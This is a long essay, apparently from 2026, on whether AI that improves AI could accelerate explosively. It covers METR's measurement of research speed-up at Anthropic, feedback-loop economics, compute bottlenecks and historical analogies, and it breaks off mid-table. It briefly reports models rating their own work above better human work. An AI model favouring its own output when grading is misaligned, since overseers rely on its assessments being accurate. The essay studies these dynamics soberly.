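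Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive while computing stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better software and larger training runs, and that faster research speeds up only the software part. If each used to supply half of the progress in models, and training runs keep growing at their old pace, then making software progress 1.8 times as fast makes total progress (1.8 + 1)/2 = 1.4 times as fast.

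| Quantity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 |
| Speed of software progress | 1.8 |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.4 |

The top row may already be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, developers using AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa also says his METR colleagues have produced things they would never have built by hand, such as a chart of every dependency between a project's tasks. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

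Anthropic's October filing reported that code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This figure is less useful than the earlier eightfold one. Kwa tested how much his answer depends on whether extra code can substitute for other research work. When code rises eightfold, the researcher's gain stays between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions, but when it rises 45-fold, the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12. Code output also rose more than fivefold between the two quarters, and nobody has suggested that research did the same.

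Cotra, who also works at METR, works backwards from the overall speedup to the gain in labour it would require. She estimates that for models to improve twice as fast overall, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, the gain in labour must be the square of that, four to nine times. The required gain may now be about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive with AI, up from a median of 4 times in a March survey of 130 staff.

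Self-reported speedups from AI deserve some suspicion. In METR's 2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### METR's assessment

The best evidence on actual speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or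 3.

The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that unreleased models are important to the evidence because the released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, when Mythos appeared, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

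METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI. The reasons for this guess are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

AI's contribution may be smaller. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. So a new training method can nearly double the pace when AI does little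 of the research. However, METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so the new acceleration comes on top of it.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but computing for experiments is separate from training. Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI or the computers when AI makes extra computers worth buying. Tadepalli credits the computers, which is better for measuring closure because they are an outside input.

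*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version of the document was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on the models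 it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen current models do. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

### What people still do better

AI's share of research depends on how well it handles work that nobody has specified in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% matched the weak model's own performance and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week had reached 23%. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

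Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement, but because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

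Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and published the results in November 2026 as "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

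Epoch studies the AI industry and does not train leading models, so its tasks differ from Anthropic's. A model can also perform worse than an employee and still save that employee a lot of time. Still, the results help explain how Claude can work on nearly everything at Anthropic while doing nothing entirely alone. OpenAI's experience is similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

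Researchers had expected much of this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Anthropic now seems to be well into the second of these stages. One researcher at an AI company had looked forward to a tool that would let him code five times as fast.

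They disagreed about the last stage, explosive growth. Academics were more sceptical of it than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in what they are building. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found many of them through their work on self-improvement or through personal contacts. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

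Seventeen expected companies to keep their most capable research models increasingly to themselves. METR's assessment partly supports this, since it needed unreleased models to establish that progress had sped up.

### Closure, gain and generation time in AI research

Closure can be roughly measured. At Anthropic, AI led about a quarter of the work in August 2026 and took part in nearly all of it. That is well beyond anything in toolmaking, and closer to full research work than chip-design software came. But the figure counts choosing a research goal as one task among thousands, and it excludes the people who make the chips and supply the electricity. Claude also produced the ratings, which is a weakness if models favour their own work, as Epoch found. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

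The gain is still a guess, but METR's figures allow a crude estimate if a year is treated as one generation. In the year to October 2026, AI added about 0.8 of what used to be a year's progress, and the previous year's improvements were worth about 1, so the gain was about 0.8. METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives a gain of 0.24, and its higher figure of 3 gives 1.6. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, the central estimate falls below 0.5. Even this range is rough, because older improvements also helped and recent ones will go on helping. Since the range includes values above and below 1, it doesn't show whether the loop could sustain itself.

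Some links in the loop are better established than others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a loop in which better models provide more research labour, that labour leads to research progress, and the progress leads to better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but he changed his mind far less about the second. A doubling of speed rules out the most severe shortages of computing power for experiments, but such a shortage could still appear later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of possible obstacles is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

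Generation time is the easiest of the three to measure. An agent can test a change to a small training program in five minutes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run its 80 rounds. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can keep improving a finished model with further training and use each better version almost at once. So far the fast loops have made modest gains without changing the underlying model, while most of the large gains have come from new models. The slow loop therefore seems to limit the overall speed, as it did in Fermi's pile.

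## Would AI that improves AI grow in a new way, or only faster?

If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed there, progress would follow the same curve as before, but ten years' worth would happen every year. That alone could be dangerous, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth would be of a new kind only if the progress already made kept raising the pace, without more people, chips or money from outside.

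### The standard equation

Economists have an equation that separates the two cases. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*,

where *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace and *r* is the returns exponent, as in Kremer's model. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *cA*^(*r*−1), which stays constant if *r* is 1, rises as the software improves if *r* is above 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

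To see where *r* comes from, start with human researchers. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each.

The exponent *λ* describes crowding among researchers. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

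The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before.

With a fixed number of people, *r* is just 1 − *β*, and growth slows down whenever ideas get harder to find. But AI researchers run on computers. If a company has a fixed amount of hardware, *H*, software that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many of them, so *L* = *HA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

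d*A*/d*t* = *δH*^*λ* × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *cA*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

So *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, and growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*.

Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The pace stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

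In the general equation, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*r*−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. That is 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if *r* is 0.8. Here is what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 years |
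| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 41.8 | 20.2 years |

In the top row, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last, though the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about twenty years. The rows are not far apart early on, since the first three doublings take 32 months in the top row and 42 in the bottom row.

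### Estimates of the exponent

Researchers can estimate these numbers before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the result as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. This number is the ratio *λ*/*β*. They also label it *r*, and it is above 1 exactly when the exponent *r* is above 1.

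The same ratio is the gain of a fully automated loop. Software that is 1% better can run 1% more AI researchers, who in the long run improve it by a further *λ*/*β* per cent.

Epoch AI's central estimate of this ratio for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but Eth and Davidson consider those fields less relevant to leading AI systems.

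Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third range excludes values below 1, at which the loop would slow down.

Averaging the central estimates gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* = 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

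The value of *λ* in this calculation looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Jones introduced *λ* to describe crowding and expected it to be at most 1. The data determine the ratio of *λ* to *β* better than either one alone. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio stays the same, *β* is 0.72 and *r* is 1.28. Progress still becomes ten times as fast, but reaching that speed takes 23 months and requires software almost 4,000 times as efficient, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation. A limit on how efficient software can be would therefore matter much more.

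Other errors could push the estimates either way. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI systems doing research depends on how efficiently a company can run one. They mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, which would raise the ratio. They also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so they may credit researchers with progress that larger computers made possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's own essay, calls for targeted experiments because the existing data are weak.

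### Computing power for experiments

A company can copy an AI researcher, but not the computers it needs for experiments. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, against 10% for final training runs. If the number of researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, the researchers may have to wait for computers.

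The effect on *r* depends on how large the experiments have to be. Greenblatt's estimate that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45 allows a rough calculation, with *β* at 0.72 as before.

If small experiments are good enough, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to *A*, *r* stays at 1.28, and the loop speeds up. But researchers may have to test their ideas at close to the full size of the newest models. Companies use better software mainly to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a full-size test needs as much compute as before. In that case only labour grows with *A*, *r* is 1 + 0.55 − 0.72 = 0.83, and the loop slows down.

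Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and more research might improve those predictions.

On the other hand, some ideas help much only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, greatly improves models trained with a lot of computing power but only slightly improves the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not help until someone built a bigger computer to use them.

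Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which adds a second loop through the economy. This loop is slower because making chips and building data centres takes time.

### Can growth become vertical?

When *r* is above 1, the standard equation reaches infinity on a definite date, as Solomonoff's did. Researchers who use such equations expect them to fail before that date, but disagree about how closely AI might follow the curve until then. In August 2026, Ord proved that reaching infinity on a definite date requires much more than large gains.

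The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, someone has to finish a round of work before its results can help with the following round. Suppose *r* is 2, *c* is 1 and *A* starts at 1. In the continuous equation, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If each round takes a year and adds *A*² at the end, the sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

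After five years, *A* has risen more than three-million-fold, which is an explosion by any ordinary standard. But it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a vertical limit. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, and the gains must add up to more than any fixed amount. If the rounds last 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they all fit into 2 units of time, and adding just 1 to *A* in each round is enough. If they last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total has no limit, and the curve can't become vertical however large the gains are. The same is true if no round can be shorter than some fixed time.

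A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the fifth year of the example, *A* doubles almost eleven times, or once every 34 days, although a round still takes a year. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but the pattern would never produce a vertical limit even if it continued. Ord concludes that short-term measurements can't show where a loop is heading, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

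The choice of units can also make a measure reach infinity in a finite time, even when this means very little. If an AI system improves at a task until it never makes a mistake, its success rate reaches 100%, but the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. Ord warns that METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks didn't test.

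Generation times in AI probably have a minimum, because the slow loops involve developing new training methods and new chips. Ord considers it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI took over the research and each round got shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off later as the possible improvements ran out.

### How strong is the loop now?

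Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to an acceleration that could sustain itself without growth in outside inputs. Software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling the effort again should triple efficiency again. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch's benchmark index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

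Actual productivity gains per point seem to be smaller than the required 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may not have made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Dividing that by 15% gives a loop gain *k* of about 0.6, at which the loop multiplies outside improvements by 2.5 but can't sustain itself.

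The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the gain even lower. But the effect of each point seems to be growing. Staff have since informally reported being 12 times as productive, which would be a gain of 17% per point if it covered the same 16 points. The models they used score higher than Opus 4.8, so the true gain per point is smaller. Labour is also only one input to research. Still, the loop may now be near the threshold.

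Crossing it might lead only to a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that job ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5%. The whole process can't become more than twice as efficient until AI can improve the other job too.

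Acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks that can be scored automatically, such as making code run faster, and these abilities matter most for self-improvement. It could improve much more slowly at work that is harder to score.

### What delay does to a strong loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds delay to a similar model. The gain in this model is

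*k* = *χa*/*σ*,

where *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how much harder research has become. If an improvement raises productivity by 3%, half of the benefit survives and research gets 2% harder, the gain is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

The formula does not include the overall speed of research. More money or staff can make progress much faster while the gain stays below 1, and a loop with a gain above 1 can start slowly.

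Delay limits how fast a strong loop can run. If an improvement takes a time *τ* to lead to better research, and the loop has a gain of *k*, the effects can't grow at a rate faster than ln(*k*)/*τ*, however many researchers there are. With a delay of half a year, they double at most once every 1.9 years if the gain is 1.2, and at most once every six months if it is 2.

Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own gain is below 1, but the gain for the pair is 1.1. This is the reverse of Engelbart's problem, because an improvement that leaks to a competitor still adds to the industry's gain.

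### Does a closed loop have to stall or explode?

Yudkowsky argued that feeding the output back into the improver should make progress either flatten out or explode, with only a narrow "keyhole" of steady growth between the two. In the standard equation, *r* has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for the doubling time to stay within a factor of two of its starting value over ten doublings, and between 0.95 and 1.05 over twenty. The estimates of *λ*/*β* allow a range of *r* more than ten times as wide as 0.9 to 1.1, so steady growth would take some luck if *r* never changed.

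But there are other ways to get steady growth. In Ord's phases, a minimum generation time turns an accelerating loop into an exponential one even if *r* is not close to 1, as long as each round improves the software by about the same percentage. This growth could still be very fast. If every round makes software 50% better, three-month rounds make it five times as good in a year, and one-month rounds make it 130 times as good. People could also hold growth near a steady rate on purpose. Forethought compares this to the Covid pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell.

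Software can improve a lot even while its progress is slowing. Eth and Davidson consider a loop in which *λ*/*β* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as good in just under a year, and progress continues to slow after that.

Burtsev's simulations, which differ only in the strength of the feedback, produce many outcomes between the extremes. In every simulation, research gets harder as AI nears a fixed ceiling.

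| Feedback | Highest gain | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to far superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to cover a wide range and took the 24 years from expert surveys, so the results are not forecasts. Still, they do not fall into two groups. Even the weak feedback, which never comes near the threshold, makes far superhuman AI arrive 22 years earlier. In the moderate case, the gain passes 1 only briefly and drops back before AI reaches human level.

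Yudkowsky's claim is strongest as a warning that a closed loop of AI improving AI would not naturally produce steady growth at a human pace. This does not mean that growth must either stop or explode overnight.

### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

Christiano accepts that AI will improve AI, but he argues that takeoff will be gradual. Before anyone has AI that is great at improving AI, he argues, someone will have AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre version will already have sped up research, so the great version will replace slightly worse AI rather than unaided people.

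Christiano takes this view because he sees improving AI as one kind of skilled work among many. The work is programming, running experiments and judging the results, and he sees no reason why AI should master these long before it masters other jobs. Within research, AI would take over some parts while people concentrated on the rest. He therefore doubts that a gain of 1 is special. He expects the loop to pass it well before takeoff, while progress is still slow by human standards, and then to speed up over years. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other work.

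The order of events so far fits his argument. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before while AI did none of the company's research entirely on its own.

The usual reply is that a smooth increase in inputs can still cross a threshold. Fermi's team built their pile layer by layer, and each layer raised the gain a little. At a gain of 0.9994, a stray neutron sets off a chain that dies out after about 1,667 neutrons (1/(1 − 0.9994)). At 1.0006, the reaction grows until someone stops it, even though the gain is only about 0.1% higher and the two piles would look almost the same brick by brick.

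The example correctly describes where each pile ends up, but the change at the threshold is gradual. After 100 generations, the reaction at 0.9994 has shrunk by 6% and the one at 1.0006 has grown by 6%. Burtsev finds the same pattern in AI. Just above the threshold, the rate of amplification is roughly proportional to how far the gain exceeds 1, so a loop that has just crossed it may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Christiano expects something close to this.

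Growth in a nuclear pile speeds up sharply at a certain point. If the gain rises by 0.6%, from 1.0006 to about 1.0066, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and it grows more than a thousand times as fast.

For AI, the equivalent would be fast loops that no longer had to wait for a new model. Ord doubts that an agent could achieve this by rewriting the code around a fixed model, because that code is a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. A more plausible route, which Chan and colleagues mention, is to keep training the same model, though they say it is unclear how far this can improve it. Cunningham's figures imply a gain of 0.6 for fast and slow loops together, so we can't tell from them how close the fast loops are to sustaining themselves.

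## How much can an imperfect precedent tell us?

Nobody has yet measured whether AI research can sustain itself, so forecasters still rely on precedents. Every precedent differs from AI in some obvious way, since a lathe can't think and a gene can't plan an experiment. But a comparison can be informative despite large differences, or misleading despite many similarities.

### When does a similarity count as evidence?

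In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble Earth. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument to explain Mary Hesse's scheme, a table with facts about the familiar case in one column and the matching facts about the new case in another. Hesse calls the similarities between the columns horizontal relations, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect the facts within one column, such as any effect a moon has on whether its planet supports life.

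Reid had plenty of horizontal relations (similarities between the two cases) but hardly any vertical ones (causal links within each case), because nobody knew which of the similarities mattered for life. Hesse requires that the shared features cause the outcome in the familiar case, and that the new case lack nothing essential to that cause. Physicists, for example, once modelled heat flow on fluid flow. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

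The philosopher Paul Bartha loosened both conditions. He accepts a clear statistical or mathematical link in place of a causal one, and he judges whether a difference is critical by the conclusion someone wants to draw. Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning shows why this helps. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction.

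Counting similarities cannot replace such a link. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that Mars might have had life. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

Now suppose someone argues that AI will improve at a steady pace because computer chips did.

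| | Chip design | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Designers use the product to develop its successor | Yes | Yes |
| Research gets harder as the product improves | Yes | Yes |
| A better product means faster or more numerous researchers | No | Yes, as far as AI does the research |
| Pace of improvement | Steady for decades | Unknown |

The two similarities are real, but they don't explain the steady pace. Chips improved steadily because the industry kept hiring more people, who thought no faster than their predecessors. If AI does the research, that cause disappears, and the argument fails Hesse's test. The history of chips is therefore almost worthless as evidence that AI will improve steadily, but it is good evidence that AI research will get harder as it advances, because in both fields researchers tend to find the easier improvements first.

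Some analogies consist only of shared mathematics. Electric current in a wire and water flow in a pipe, for example, obey equations of the same form. Fermi's nuclear pile and a self-improving system share the formula 1/(1−*k*) for the total effect of one event when the gain *k* is below 1. But the value of *k* for the pile doesn't apply to AI, because we can't learn from uranium how many further improvements one improvement in AI will set off.

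The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good analogy rests on particular facts that hold in both cases. For example, when Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he could infer that the moon had mountains because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. For self-improvement, the nearest thing to such a fact is the equation for producing ideas, which economists have applied to both human populations and AI software. If it holds for both, the precedents are most useful for testing the equation and estimating its exponents, however little they resemble AI in other ways.

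### Which class does AI belong to?

Forecasters who count past cases also have trouble deciding which cases to count. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Men his age, smokers and marathon runners have different survival rates. The insurer can look for people who belong to all three groups, but if it also tries to match his job, diet and street, it will soon have no one left to compare him with.

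This is the reference class problem. Critics usually raise it against people who define probability as how often something happens, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a forecast. He answers that probabilities are always conditional. The man has one probability of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no unconditional probability of reaching 80. Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which probability to use.

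The same reasoning shows why calling AI unprecedented tells us little. Any event has endless properties, so a detailed enough description makes it the first of its kind, while a vague enough one, such as "a new technology", gives it thousands of precedents. A new bridge may be the first of exactly its length across a certain river. A new property matters if it changes the causes at work. The bridge's exact length probably doesn't affect whether it stands, but a product that can do its designers' thinking removes the main reason chips improved at a steady pace.

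With many cases, a forecaster can at least find out which reference classes predict well. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes estimating one person's probability from making predictions about many people, and argues that having many cases helps. An insurer with a million customers can check whether smoking or running better predicts their deaths. AI may go through only one takeoff, and nobody can check forecasts of it until it has happened.

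The research group AI Impacts used past technologies as its reference class when it examined whether AI would advance suddenly. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A jump in chess programs' ratings in 2007, for example, equaled a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare across technologies, and the group had verified only about five of them. It started from this low rate and asked whether any argument gave reason to think a large jump was more likely for AI.

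One of the arguments was recursive self-improvement. AI Impacts noted that this would not strictly produce a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that growth might speed up so quickly that it looked like one. The group objected that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate, so pointing out that AI has one is not enough. It knew of no strong reason to think this loop was exceptional and found the argument unconvincing, though it left the wider question open.

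It also described two ways to make the argument strong. One was to give a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. The other was to build a quantitative model, based on current relationships between the relevant variables, that implied very fast growth. Forethought and others have since built such models. Most of their central estimates for AI software imply accelerating growth, but the ranges usually include slowing growth too. The case is clearly stronger than in 2018, but not settled.

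AI Impacts' objection also depends on a very broad class. Positive feedback loops include savings accounts, bank runs and microphones that squeal near a loudspeaker. These have little in common with AI research except that their output feeds back into their input. Loops whose products make most of the further improvements form a much smaller class, with a more mixed record. EURISKO stalled, while the loop between human population and knowledge accelerated for thousands of years and transformed the planet.

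The record of technology can also help explain why sudden advances are rare. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) argues that most technologies combine many small inventions and still work fairly well when a few are missing. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and a long series of improvements led from the arquebus to the musket and the rifle. Powered flight and the atomic bomb were exceptions. So few people were working on powered flight that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The atomic bomb arrived suddenly because a chain reaction needs many parts to be in place at once.

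AI research already gets plenty of effort, so a sudden jump would need a threshold more like the bomb's. According to the essay, self-improvement alone does not provide one, and weaker self-improvement will come first, as Christiano also believes. If so, self-improvement is a good reason to expect fast progress, but it implies sudden progress only if the ability to self-improve appears suddenly.

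### Putting numbers on a precedent

Bayes's theorem gives a way to estimate how far a precedent should change someone's mind. Suppose someone is unsure what would happen in a loop where AI does all the work of improving AI. They think it equally likely that the loop would explode (the "runaway" view) or run out of improvements (the "fizzle" view). They then learn that a past loop with low closure, such as toolmaking, did not run away.

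On the fizzle view you would have expected that, with a probability of perhaps 0.99. But you would have expected it on the runaway view as well, because people did nearly all the work and the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Say the probability there is 0.95. The theorem tells you to multiply your odds by the ratio of the two numbers:

0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04.

Even odds become 1.04 to 1, so your confidence in the fizzle view rises from 50% to 51%.

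Closure matters so much because a partly closed loop has a proportionally smaller gain, as with Engelbart's team. Suppose that, on the runaway view, a fully closed loop has a gain of 3. At 1% closure the gain is 0.03, and at 10% it is 0.3, so both loops should die out on either view. At 50% closure the gain is 1.5, so if the loop died out anyway, that would be real evidence against the runaway view.

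The probabilities below are only illustrations, but they show how quickly the weight of a precedent grows.

| Closure of a loop that did not run away | Probability on the fizzle view | Probability on the runaway view | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in fizzle, starting from 50% |
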